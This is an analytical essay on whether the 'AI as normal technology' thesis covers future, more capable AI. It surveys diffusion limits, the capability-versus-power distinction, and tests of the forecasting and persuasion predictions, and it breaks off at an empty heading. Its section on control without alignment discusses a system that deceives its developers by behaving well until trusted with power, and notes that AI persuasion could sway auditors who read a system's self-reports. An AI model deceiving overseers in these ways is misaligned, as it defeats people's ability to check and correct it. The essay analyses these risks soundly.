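# Whether the "normal technology" view of AI separates present tools from more capable future systems

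## What the normal technology view claims, and about which systems

According to the normal technology view of artificial intelligence (AI), AI's effects on society will follow the pattern of earlier powerful technologies, such as electricity and the internet, and people can stay in control of it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, named the view in *AI as Normal Technology*, a long essay published in April 2025. They contrast it with the superintelligence view, which is that AI will soon far exceed people at nearly all cognitive work and change the world soon after. The best-known statement of the superintelligence view, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues called *AI 2027*, had come out two weeks before the essay. Kokotajlo and colleagues later replied in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which disputes,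 among other things, that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists.

Most of the argument since then has been about speed and danger, but the first question is which systems the word "normal" describes. A chatbot that drafts letters fits fairly easily into the same category as electricity and the internet, but it is less obvious that the category includes a system that designs new organisms, solves problems that have defeated mathematicians, or does the research that produces its own successor.

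### Three claims in one

Narayanan and Kapoor use the statement "AI is normal technology" to describe current AI, predict its foreseeable future and prescribe how people should treat it. These three claims rest on different evidence, and one could be wrong even if another is right.

"AI as Normal Technology" describes today's AI as a tool that people are adopting more slowly than the headlines suggest. It cites a survey which found that 40% of American adults used generative AI (systems that produce text or images) in August 2024. Most of them used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

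Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will transform the economy over decades, and they accept that its capabilities will probably increase indefinitely. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of telling AI systems what to do and supervising them, much as factory work turned from manual labour into running machines. They present this as the median outcome, put no probabilities on it and leave military AI out. They also make two testable predictions, that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Their reason is that skilled people already work close to the irreducible error in these tasks, which remains because the outcome is partly random.

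The normal technology view holds that people can and should keep control of AI, and that this takes neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to build resilience, the capacity to absorb shocks and limit the damage, and they oppose restricting powerful AI to a few approved actors. It matters most here which systems count as "normal", because advice that is sound for one kind of system could be very bad for another. By their own account, spreading open-source AI widely would help people govern a normal technology but would risk unleashing a superintelligence.

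### The terms of the dispute

A general-purpose technology is one that many sectors use and that changes how they work. Electricity is the standard example. Factory owners who replaced the steam engine with an electric generator gained little. The gains came when they rebuilt the whole factory around the production line, with power wherever a machine needed it, and changed how they hired and trained workers, a process that took about forty years.

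Narayanan and Kapoor derive a chain of stages from cases like this. Researchers develop methods, companies turn them into applications, and people and organisations adopt the applications and change how they work. Paul Ohm, who reviewed their work for the online law journal Jotwell in June 2026, gives an example from his own field. A new large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, is a method. A legal research tool that runs on the model is an application, and adoption happens when large numbers of law firms start using the tool.

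Narayanan and Kapoor call the last process diffusion, and they stress that it means actual use, not availability. In a conversation written up by the technology publisher O'Reilly, Narayanan gave the example of ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Fewer than 1% of free users and fewer than 7% of paying users used them on a given day. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to a machine-learning conference in Seoul, further divides adoption into early use and a much slower reorganisation of work. He says programmers have gone through early use of AI coding tools, but the reorganisation has hardly begun even for them.

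Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no settled definition. METR's *AGI*, an overview from a group that tests AI models, gives the common definition of a hypothetical system at least as capable as people across the vast majority of cognitive tasks. People often picture a system that does everything out of the box, such as preparing a tax return and a court filing without any company having built an application for either. Narayanan sorts the definitions into those about thinking as humans do and those about doing economically valuable work. He agrees that AGI is already here on one reading of the economic kind, since he thinks existing models could transform the economy over a couple of decades without improving.

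Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. A common example is a system that finds cures for cancer that generations of researchers have missed. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the idea incoherent as people usually frame it. They argue that intelligence is not a single scale for ranking species and machines, and that what matters for society is power, the ability to change one's surroundings. Humans gained theirs through knowledge and tools, with little change in their biology. In September 2026, Donald Trump proposed at the United Nations that people say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Sinha, *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, 2026), so a politician who uses the term may now mean only today's AI.

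Recursive self-improvement is AI systems doing the research that makes better AI systems, which can then continue that research. Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) forecasts that it might begin with leading AI companies growing from a few thousand staff each to effective workforces of tens and then hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them software. Narayanan warns that the phrase covers very different feats. It can mean that a language model suggests changes to a design, an automatic test tries them out and the system keeps what works, which he regards as little more than an automated search for better settings. It can also mean that AI replaces the creativity of the whole worldwide community of AI researchers.

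### What "normal" means

"Normal" has caused more confusion than any of these other terms. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity in the second sentence of their essay, yet many readers thought they were saying that AI is not a big deal. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) explains that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. Nobody could have predicted the effects of cars and social media from how they worked, and chatbots have already surprised most observers, for instance by becoming companions to their users. Narayanan and Kapoor write that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but they kept "normal" to signal an alternative to the belief that AI is an exception to everything that came before it. Narayanan told his audience in Seoul that the comparison is with the industrial revolution, not "a hammer or a toothbrush".

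Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies. They say they are not sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones, and they admit that many readers find their claim almost tautological.

Other writers use the word differently. The historian of technology Lee Vinsel uses it to describe something people can observe today. His *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026) finds that people are taking generative AI into their lives in so ordinary a way that it is "boring even". That claim is much narrower than Narayanan and Kapoor's, and it could be true whatever later systems do. Audrey Watters, a critic of educational technology, rejects the label in *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026) and draws attention to its rhetorical force. Ohm likes the label for that same force because, in his view, it puts the burden of proof on those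 who expect the coming decades to be unlike anything in the history of technology. That may be a fair way to begin an argument, but assigning the burden of proof provides no evidence about future systems.

### How far the claim reaches

Narayanan and Kapoor describe a world in which AI is "far more advanced than it is today". They write "We do not know" about what comes after that world. They compare themselves to someone at the dawn of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have prepared for an industrial society but could not have predicted electricity or computers. Readers can therefore take "normal" to cover today's tools, the next few decades, or all AI.

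The normal technology view covers future AI systems as well as present tools. The second of the four parts of *AI as Normal Technology* is about work and control in a world with AI that did not exist when the essay was written. The abstract of Narayanan's Stanford talk, *Adapting to the Transformation of Knowledge Work*, opens with the possibility that AI will automate most cognitive labour, which he thinks is worth taking seriously.

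Choosing between the other two readings is harder because the guide contains support for both. It says that the thesis is true "not just" of today's AI and would hold even if AI began to improve itself, since many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the system. But it also allows that parts of the framework may need revision for a future further off than anyone can anticipate. A footnote adds that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement arrives. By July 2026 Narayanan was calling the framework correct and useful "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and he gave recursive self-improvement as an example of a possible cause.

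These statements are consistent if read as a prediction. Narayanan expects self-improvement, if it comes, to follow the usual pattern of slow diffusion, and he concedes that the framework fails if it does not. But readers can infer little about later systems from a framework that holds until there is a discontinuity, unless someone specifies what would count as one.

Ohm, though a friendly reader, misplaces the boundary of the normal period. When he quotes the essay's passage about the Industrial Revolution, he replaces "the scenario we describe in Part II" with a bracketed gloss about AI models achieving "superintelligence". This extends the normal period up to the arrival of superintelligence. But Part II describes advanced AI that people still control, and Narayanan and Kapoor state there that it is not superintelligent. They decline to look past that stage.

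### Four ways to draw a line

Anyone who separates present AI tools from more capable future systems has to say how the two differ. People in this debate draw the distinction in at least four ways.

One way to separate present tools from future systems is by what they can do, such as solving an open problem in mathematics, designing a working organism or running an AI laboratory without people. People can check whether a system has crossed such a line. AGI is the vaguest line of this kind, and the AI policy researcher Helen Toner would rather not use it. Toner (2026) advises those who predict a phase change to name the milestone that would trigger it, such as fully automated AI research, and to say why. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no threshold of capability will bring sudden effects. The Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation,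 is a precedent for their argument. Researchers aimed at it for decades because they assumed that a machine able to pass could take over all sorts of complex work. Language models can now arguably pass, and the test has lost most of its meaning.

One possible line separates tools from autonomous agents, or what Narayanan and Kapoor call "a separate species". A system could be superb at mathematics and still be a tool, while a mediocre system that people had put in charge of a company might not be. The same system can fall on either side, depending on how people deploy it. Narayanan complains that the industry treats agents that collaborate with a person the same as agents that automate a task, as if running an agent unattended were enough to turn it into the second kind. He thinks engineers should train and equip the two differently. He also thinks a future in which AI owns and runs companies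 would be dystopian even if the AI behaved well, so for him the line is partly one that people should refuse to cross.

One possible line between present and future systems is the limit of what people can foresee. It depends on human knowledge, so inspecting a machine could not show which side of the line it is on. Systems beyond that limit are too remote to plan for, but that does not make them abnormal. The *AI 2027* team has pressed Narayanan and Kapoor to say what 2035 or 2045 will look like and considers their silence a defect. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such scenarios make sense only to someone who already holds the superintelligence view. Their reply is coherent, but it postpones the question about later systems.

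By one test, AI remains a normal technology, however capable it becomes, as long as experiments, regulators, habits and institutions determine how quickly it affects the world. Clinical trials of a new treatment, for example, often need thousands of people and 10 to 15 years, so even if an AI system proposed a perfect drug tomorrow, the drug would still have to go through trials.

The four lines may fall in different places. If an AI system proved a famous conjecture, it would cross a capability line but might not change how any hospital or court works. Two people could agree on all the facts about the proof and still disagree about whether AI is a normal technology.

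There are four main positions in that disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that the external limits on today's AI will also bind future AI. Others liken AI to markets, institutions and natural systems, which people live with and govern even though no one fully understands or controls them. A third view is that AI is normal now but would stop being so if a system that matches the best humans across the board arrived within a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accepted this conditional, as did the *AI 2027* team, in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Finally, some writers, including oliviahelens in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, hold that the label already fails for today's systems.

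## The case that the same limits bind present and future AI

An AI model's benefits and harms begin only when people use it, and Narayanan and Kapoor base their case on this fact. They describe a long causal chain between a gain in capability and a change in society, with many points at which people can intervene. Many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the AI system, so no system could remove them by improving its own design.

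There is plenty of historical evidence that the stages between a new method and its effects are slow. It is harder to establish whether they would be as slow for a far more capable AI system, because AI might help people work out how to rebuild a factory, which electricity could not do.

### A speed limit at each stage

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Narayanan and Kapoor compare two kinds of machine that improved through practice. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned in a few hours to play chess better than any human. It did so by playing against itself, with little more than the rules and enough computing power. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, but it took more than two decades. Better software let them drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data for improving the software. Developers could make each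 round of driving only somewhat larger than the one before because a car that makes a mistake can kill someone, whereas AlphaZero could lose any number of games without hurting anyone.

Mistakes in most work are more serious than in chess but less serious than in driving. A botched travel booking, for example, is costly enough that no company would let an AI agent learn the job by botching thousands of them. Much of what an organisation knows is also unwritten, so an agent may have to learn it separately in each firm, and privacy concerns discourage firms from pooling their data. New scientific and social knowledge takes even longer to acquire, because finding out whether a drug works or how an economic policy changes behaviour requires experiments on people. Narayanan and Kapoor think societies probably will not, and should not, let AI developers scale up such experiments quickly.

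Safety is a major limit on adoption. Epic, a maker of hospital software, sold a tool that predicted sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool seemed highly accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had already made. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behavior in order to make decisions about them, such as assessments of criminal risk. Most still relied on simple statistical techniques that are decades old.

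Institutions take even longer to change. Air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are plain. Factories took forty years to benefit from electricity, as the economic historian Paul David documented. A better dynamo would not have shortened that delay, because the factories themselves had to change.

These cases show that outside limits exist, but some would hold more firmly than others against a more capable system. A clinical trial has to wait for patients to get better or worse, and no improvement in software shortens that wait. The self-driving car is a weaker example. A teenager can learn to drive in a few dozen hours on the same dangerous roads, so the twenty years depended on how the cars learned as well as on the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor consider systems that learn from little experience.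 They note that language models can already pick up a new task from a few examples, though only for a limited set of tasks, and they doubt that any single breakthrough will extend this to all tasks. They may be right, but the argument was supposed to work without forecasting what future systems will be able to do, and their reply relies on such a forecast.

Other limits last only as long as people keep them. A rule that only licensed people may practise law would bar even a perfect AI lawyer until legislators repealed it. Narayanan and Kapoor half acknowledge this when they write that the limits "are (and should be)" external to AI systems. Their thesis is partly a forecast that the limits will last and partly advice to keep them, and a government that wanted faster growth could reject that advice.

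The "normal technology" view also has an economic argument for gradual change. When people automate a task, it becomes cheap and its value falls, and workers move to tasks that machines cannot yet do, including some that do not exist today. AI could therefore automate every task that people now perform without making human labour superfluous. Workers have moved to new tasks repeatedly after the introduction of earlier machines, but the argument requires that there always be some further task that employers would rather pay a person to do.

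### Capability and power

To argue that AI will also stay under control, Narayanan and Kapoor split "intelligence" into capability, which is what a system can do, and power over its surroundings. A system that can write flawless instructions for a bank transfer has a capability, but no power over anyone's money until a bank gives it access to an account.

People who hold the superintelligence view worry that growing capability will give AI systems more and more power, and that this power will lead to a loss of human control. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect capability to keep growing, but they would keep AI systems from gaining that power. Those who hold the superintelligence view doubt that anyone can do this with an extremely capable system, so they try to make sure that it will use its power well. Narayanan told the podcast *Hard Fork* that power belongs to the AI system and its environment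 together, and that the environment "is something that we control". The Berkman Klein Center's *Meta on Trial + Is A.I. a 'Normal' Technology?* (2025) reproduced his remarks. He again distinguished capability from power in October, on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026).

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with people who use AI, rather than with people alone, as is usual. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with its help. A doctor with a diagnostic system can do whatever the system does and add anything she knows herself. They admit that chess is an exception, because it depends so heavily on fast calculation that a human working with a chess program can hardly do better than accept its moves. But they think few real tasks resemble chess. Where superhuman speed does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, they think engineers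 can build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and leave people in charge of the whole.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that superintelligence is either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. They reject the idea of a single scale of intelligence, so they consider it incoherent to define superintelligence as a point far above humans on that scale. If the term means a system that far exceeds people at nearly everything, they think it is impossible because those people will have AI too, and because skilled people already do many tasks about as well as anyone could. Narayanan ended his July 2026 keynote with the hopeful version of this idea, a "co-superintelligence" of humans and AI.

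The comparison with people who use AI, however, assumes that the AI works for them. If the doctor's diagnostic system had aims of its own and hid what it knew, adding its abilities to hers would be a mistake, like counting a dishonest accountant's skills among his client's assets. The argument that superintelligence is impossible therefore assumes that people control their AI systems, which the distinction between capability and power was meant to help establish. The comparison also assumes that the human contributes something. If more and more tasks turned out like chess, people acting with AI would mostly be approving what it proposed.

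### Control without alignment

Alignment is the effort to make an AI system act as its developers and users intend. Many researchers consider it unsolved for very capable systems, and people who hold the superintelligence view see this as the central problem. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that people can control AI without alignment, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

Narayanan and Kapoor would control AI with ordinary methods from engineering and computer security. Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets access only to what its task requires. An AI bookkeeper that can read invoices but cannot send payments will not empty the company's account, whatever its aims. Circuit breakers halt a process when it passes a set threshold. Regulators tightened stock-trading circuit breakers after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part.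 Engineers can also make actions reversible, or use a simple, reliable AI system to monitor a more capable one. Narayanan and Kapoor do not want a person to approve every action, because they expect that the person would start approving actions without checking them or the company would lose out to a less careful rival.

They think companies will mostly want such controls, because badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. Their main example is again the self-driving car. Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, leads the industry. Cruise deployed its cars more aggressively and fell behind after it lost its licence, and Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. Their counterexample is social media, where companies neglected the harms of their recommendation algorithms for years, partly because social harms are much harder to trace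 to a product than crashes are to a car. Some uses of AI will cause harms that are similarly hard to trace, and market pressure will not be enough for those uses.

The hardest case for control is a system that deceives its developers. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations trust a system with important decisions only after it has done well at unimportant ones. If a robot stole paperclips because it was told to fetch them from a shop as quickly as possible, its owners would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. This works for a clumsy system, but not for one that behaves well until it has power, because that system would pass all the early tests. Narayanan and Kapoor call this "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. Developers can examine a system's internals, use AI to help detect deception, and rely on further defences if the first ones fail.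 The history of electricity cannot settle whether that is enough, because the answer depends on how capable the detectors are compared with the systems they inspect.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that the economic and safety arguments overlap so little that a reader can coherently accept one without the other. The journalist Derek Thompson did so in May 2026, when he considered whether AI is normal in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. By their account, he agrees with them about jobs, but he is far more pessimistic about safety. He thinks AI is unlike earlier technologies because it develops dangerous abilities that even its developers did not foresee, and that this justifies extraordinary government measures, such as restricting what companies may release.

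In their reply, Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that slow adoption protects workers but does not protect anyone from attackers, who can use a new tool without waiting for an organisation to adopt it. For protection against misuse, they rely on defenders gaining at least as much from AI as attackers do, and on societies becoming more resilient. They oppose restricting AI itself because it has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium, and because hostile states can match the best systems within months. But they also complain that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience, and warn that policymakers who keep neglecting it may have to take extraordinary measures after all. People therefore still have to build part of the protection against misuse. If attackers' tools improve faster than governments act, a limit that held for a weaker system may not hold for a stronger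 one.

Both arguments start from the premise that superintelligence is incoherent or impossible. A reader who rejects that premise has a reason to doubt both, including the economic argument that many people find easy to accept.

### What could count against the view

In the summer of 2025, many people found OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointing and took a new interest in the normal technology view. Narayanan and Kapoor told these readers that they might have misunderstood it. The view predicts slow effects even if capabilities keep improving fast, so a weak model is not evidence for it, and a breakthrough "announced tomorrow" should not make anyone more sceptical of it. This is even-handed, but if no laboratory result can count against the view, some other kind of evidence must be able to.

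The general advice to ignore breakthroughs when judging the "normal technology" view is too strong, because some, such as recursive self-improvement, would count against it. Narayanan and Kapoor do not think self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, but they admit that they are more likely to be wrong if it arrives. This implies some doubt, because if they were certain, its arrival would not affect their thesis. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone is 90% confident in the thesis, and expects self-improvement with a probability of 20% if the thesis is true and 80% if it is false. If self-improvement then arrives, their confidence should drop to about 69%. Clear progress towards self-improvement should also lower their confidence, but by less.

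Narayanan and Kapoor say that anyone who accepts their causal account, in which AI's effects come from deployment and people can influence them at many points, already subscribes to the "normal technology" thesis. But that account could be true whether AI transformed the economy in three years or in thirty. Their view differs from its rivals in predicting that the transformation will take decades, and that prediction could fail even if the causal account were true.

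Narayanan and Kapoor name some things to watch. One is how fast organisations adopt new AI applications for consequential tasks. In April 2025 they had seen no rapid adoption of this kind, even without regulation. Another is their project for testing AI agents, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which they planned to turn into an early-warning system for agents that become capable of transforming a field. They expect such capabilities to test their claims about outside barriers much more severely. If agents could do most of a profession's work, a reorganisation that still took decades would be strong evidence for their view, while one that took two or three years would be strong evidence against it. Narayanan made another claim that events could disprove in his July 2026 keynote, when he argued that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

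These tests could take many years. The two predictions about forecasting and persuasion can fail much sooner.

### The forecasting prediction

The exact wording of the forecasting prediction matters for any test of it. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with "trained humans", particularly teams and especially those with simple automated tools, and the events are geopolitical ones. A standard measure of forecasting makes the irreducible error behind the prediction easier to see. The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so a lower score is better. If the true probability of an event, given everything anyone could know, is *p*, and a forecaster says *q*, the expected score is

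*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

If an event has a true probability of 70%, a perfect forecaster should expect a Brier score of 0.21, and one who says 60% should expect 0.22. More skill can remove only the 0.01 difference, because the remaining 0.21 comes from the uncertainty of the event itself. The prediction is that trained teams have already made the reducible part so small that AI has little left to gain.

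Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, objected that humans evolved on the African savanna, where nothing selected for accurate probability forecasts, so there is no reason to think they have reached the limit of forecasting accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that he had mistaken a claim about trained people with tools for one about human biology. They added that the irreducible error is not fixed, since better polling lowers it, and that research with AI could improve the training of human forecasters. They argue that large amounts of computation give no decisive advantage in forecasting, as they do in chess, and that a good team with simple tools can extract almost all the information in the data.

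That answer makes the prediction clearer but harder to test. Nobody can observe the true probability of an election result, so nobody can directly measure how close a team is to the limit. One can only compare forecasters, and humans who may use every advance in AI will rarely fall far behind it. The original wording, which limits the humans to "simple automated tools", is fairer because it rules out a team that copies its answers from the AI system it is competing against.

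If an AI system won an open tournament such as the Metaculus Cup, in which entrants forecast the same real events, the win would therefore meet only some of the conditions. The questions on elections and wars would be the right kind, but the tournament ranks individual entrants, many without formal training, and a single season's ranking depends partly on luck. A win would still be evidence against the view, especially if AI systems won season after season by wide margins. To refute the prediction as Narayanan and Kapoor wrote it, an AI system would have to clearly beat trained teams on a large number of geopolitical questions, with both sides having the same information.

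### The persuasion prediction

Narayanan and Kapoor make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies that have since tested part of that prediction. They ran between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. In three of the studies, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages about it with a human or an AI system for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was a human or an AI system. A comparison group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

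The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the proposals they thought they could argue best. The researchers paid them to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems still shifted agreement more than every human group did.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
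|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional charity canvassers | Proposals a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research and some practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This produced no statistically clear improvement, and AI still led by 4.1 points. No individual persuader was reliably better than the AI average. In the fourth study, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, while one with a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for the charity raised it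 by about 7 pence. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) covers some earlier experiments in which AI systems also out-persuaded people, including paid persuaders and political consultants.

These results meet two conditions of the prediction. The humans were trained, and AI outperformed them by a margin that most people would call meaningful. But the humans did not work in teams or with tools, and the researchers had even disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-generated text. More importantly, nobody acted against their own interest. Changing one's mind about a policy in a survey has no personal consequences, and giving away part of a £1 bonus costs very little. Narayanan and Kapoor had already raised a similar objection in April 2025, when they dismissed a test in which people could give up a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate to charity of their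 own accord. It would therefore be unfair to accuse them of changing their standard to fit the new results. Their prediction, as worded, still stands, but it may stand partly because it is so hard to test, since ethics committees are unlikely to approve a study of whether AI can persuade people to ruin themselves.

The experiments support the explanation in "AI as Normal Technology" less well than its prediction. The paper uses persuasion as an example of a task in which, unlike in chess, human slowness should hardly matter. In the experiments it mattered a great deal. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI systems wrote 294 words in less than a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues held an AI to roughly human speed and length, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable factual claims in each of its conversations fell from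 about 37 to about 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Word for word, then, the best humans were as persuasive as AI, which fits the idea that they are near a limit. But AI faces no such restriction outside the laboratory, where its speed is part of what it can do.

AI's effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9, when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, most of them about ten months after their conversations. The human persuaders' effect on opinions was no longer detectable, and neither AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. These results suggest that a campaign would be unlikely to change a country's politics with single conversations. The participants were volunteers who typed messages to strangers,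 so the results may not carry over to speech or to people who know each other.

Even a brief persuasive effect may be enough to undermine the control of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor write that control is much more tractable "if superhuman persuasion turns out to be an unfounded concern", and their methods include audits, in which people judge whether a system is safe. An auditor who reads an AI system's account of its own behaviour is in much the same position as the participants in the experiment. The auditor loses nothing at the time by believing the account, and may need to believe it only long enough to approve the system. The participants were also poor at noticing false claims. Their sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate. Controls that do not depend on anyone's judgement, such as the bookkeeper's lack of access to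 payments, avoid this problem until somebody has to decide whether to grant the access.

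## Comparisons with markets, institutions and natural systems

Narayanan and Kapoor take electricity as their main precedent for AI. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) see writing, print, markets, bureaucracies and representative democracy as closer precedents for large AI models, such as language models. All of these let people use what other people know. Steam and electricity do not, so Farrell and colleagues expect AI to have "markedly different" effects.

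Markets are a reassuring precedent in one respect. Nobody designed the world economy in detail or understands all of it, yet people live with it and govern it to some extent. If AI is the same sort of thing, people may be able to govern it without fully understanding it. How far this applies to later systems depends on what markets and AI models have in common.

### Prices, grades and language models

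A maker of car batteries needs to know what lithium costs, but not how it is mined. Farrell (2023), in *Shoggoths amongst us*, uses this example to explain an argument by the economist Friedrich Hayek. If a flood closes a large mine, the price of lithium rises and battery makers worldwide use less of it, although few of them have heard of the flood. Carmakers notice only that batteries cost more. The price combines more facts about geology, wages and shipping than any one person could keep track of into a single number that people can act on.

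That number is a "lossy" summary, meaning that it leaves out facts that nobody can recover from it. A strike or a surge in demand could have raised the price by the same amount as the flood, and the battery maker could not tell from the price which had happened. Some facts never affect the price at all. Unless a government taxes carbon emissions, for example, the price of lithium need not reflect the harm from a mine's emissions.

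Bureaucracies simplify by sorting people and things into categories, and a category can favour some people over others. Grain traders in nineteenth-century Chicago sorted grain into grades so that buyers did not have to inspect it. The owners of the grain elevators bought from farmers and mixed good grain with poorer grain until the blend barely qualified for the higher grade. Farmers felt they were losing money but struggled to explain how such a technical-looking scheme cheated them. Farrell and Shalizi retell this case in *AI as social technology* (2026) and expect people to have similar trouble explaining what AI is doing to them.

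A language model is a lossy summary of text. Its developers turn words into numbers and adjust the model until it predicts the next word well. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is therefore dealing indirectly with thousands of people who wrote earlier applications, and with the workers who rated the model's answers. Because developers train models to do well on average, models do worst in rare or new situations, and their output may not show it.

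Farrell and Shalizi's *Behold the AI shoggoth* (2023), published in The Economist, takes up an internet joke that depicts a language model as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror fiction. Lovecraft's shoggoths rebelled against their makers, and the people who spread the joke feared a "Singularity", in which AI overtakes humanity and may destroy it. Farrell and Shalizi answered that people have lived among such monsters for centuries, as markets, bureaucracies and democracies, and that the real Singularity began with the Industrial Revolution. Shalizi added in *On Shoggothim* (2023) that language models are "still-minor members" of this family. *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies* (2025), on the economic historian Brad DeLong's blog, similarly describes the older institutions as "slow-AI" systems.

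None of these writers thinks familiar systems are safe. Central banks reduced the economy to a few variables and paid little attention to housing, where the 2008 financial crisis was building up. In Maoist China, provincial statistics exaggerated the harvests, the central authorities took crops based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved. These failures are a reason not to be reassured by AI's resemblance to a bureaucracy.

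### Better instruments or new agents

If a language model is a way of organising human knowledge, a more capable model is a better instrument rather than a new kind of agent, much as a search engine improves on a card catalogue. Farrell and colleagues draw this conclusion about large models. They say an intelligent agent perceives a changing world, revises its picture of that world as evidence comes in, and sets itself new goals. In their view, large models only sample and generate text and images, and more data and computing power will not change this.

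Their thesis covers only large models and whatever grows directly out of them. They see no reason in principle why an artificial system could not one day do what an agent does, since human brains can. They leave open the question of other designs, which they consider very far off.

Farrell repeated the thesis in August 2025, in a post quoted in *LLMs as cultural technologies* (2025). He granted that the models had improved on various measures, but pointed out that even Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had begun to play down talk of AGI. This was weak support, because executives' statements are not good evidence about the models, and it did not last. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) observes that AI companies' warnings about their own products had become much more dire by the autumn of 2026.

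How a system learns matters more. The comparison with a library fits a model that learned from human text and human ratings, but not AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself and so did not summarise anyone's knowledge. Many systems could fall in between if developers train them first on human text and then on tasks that a computer can check, such as formal proofs. A new proof of an open problem is a hard case for the thesis, because no library contained it. Farrell and colleagues have a partial answer, since they expect models to find patterns in human knowledge that no individual could see. But describing a system as a summary of existing human knowledge becomes less useful as the system discovers more by trial and error.

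Both instruments and agents can rely on lossy summaries. In *AI as social technology*, Farrell and Shalizi use the term "coarse-graining" for any simplified representation of something complex. One of their examples is the rough ranking that a troop of macaques maintains through signals of submission, which lets each monkey predict who would win a fight without remembering every past encounter. They say that no organism can do without such simplifications. Macaques are agents, so a language model's reliance on lossy summaries is no evidence that it or its successors will never be agents.

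Farrell and Shalizi have a better argument for extending their view to later systems. They claim that even AGI, if it descended from current technology, could not replace bureaucracy as enthusiasts promise, because much of an official's work is choosing between goals that have no common measure. For example, the Work Projects Administration, an American public works agency of the 1930s and 1940s, had to choose between stimulating the economy and giving the unemployed immediate help. A more intelligent system could predict the consequences of each choice more accurately, but it could not calculate how much of one goal is worth how much of the other, because there is no correct answer.

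That seems right however capable AI becomes. But human officials cannot discover the exchange rate either, and they still have to choose a policy. A government could let an AI system choose the policy instead, and the system would not need to be right in any deeper sense than the officials were. The argument therefore gives good reason to think there will always be political choices to make, but much weaker reason to think people will keep making them.

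### Evolution, ecosystems and the weather

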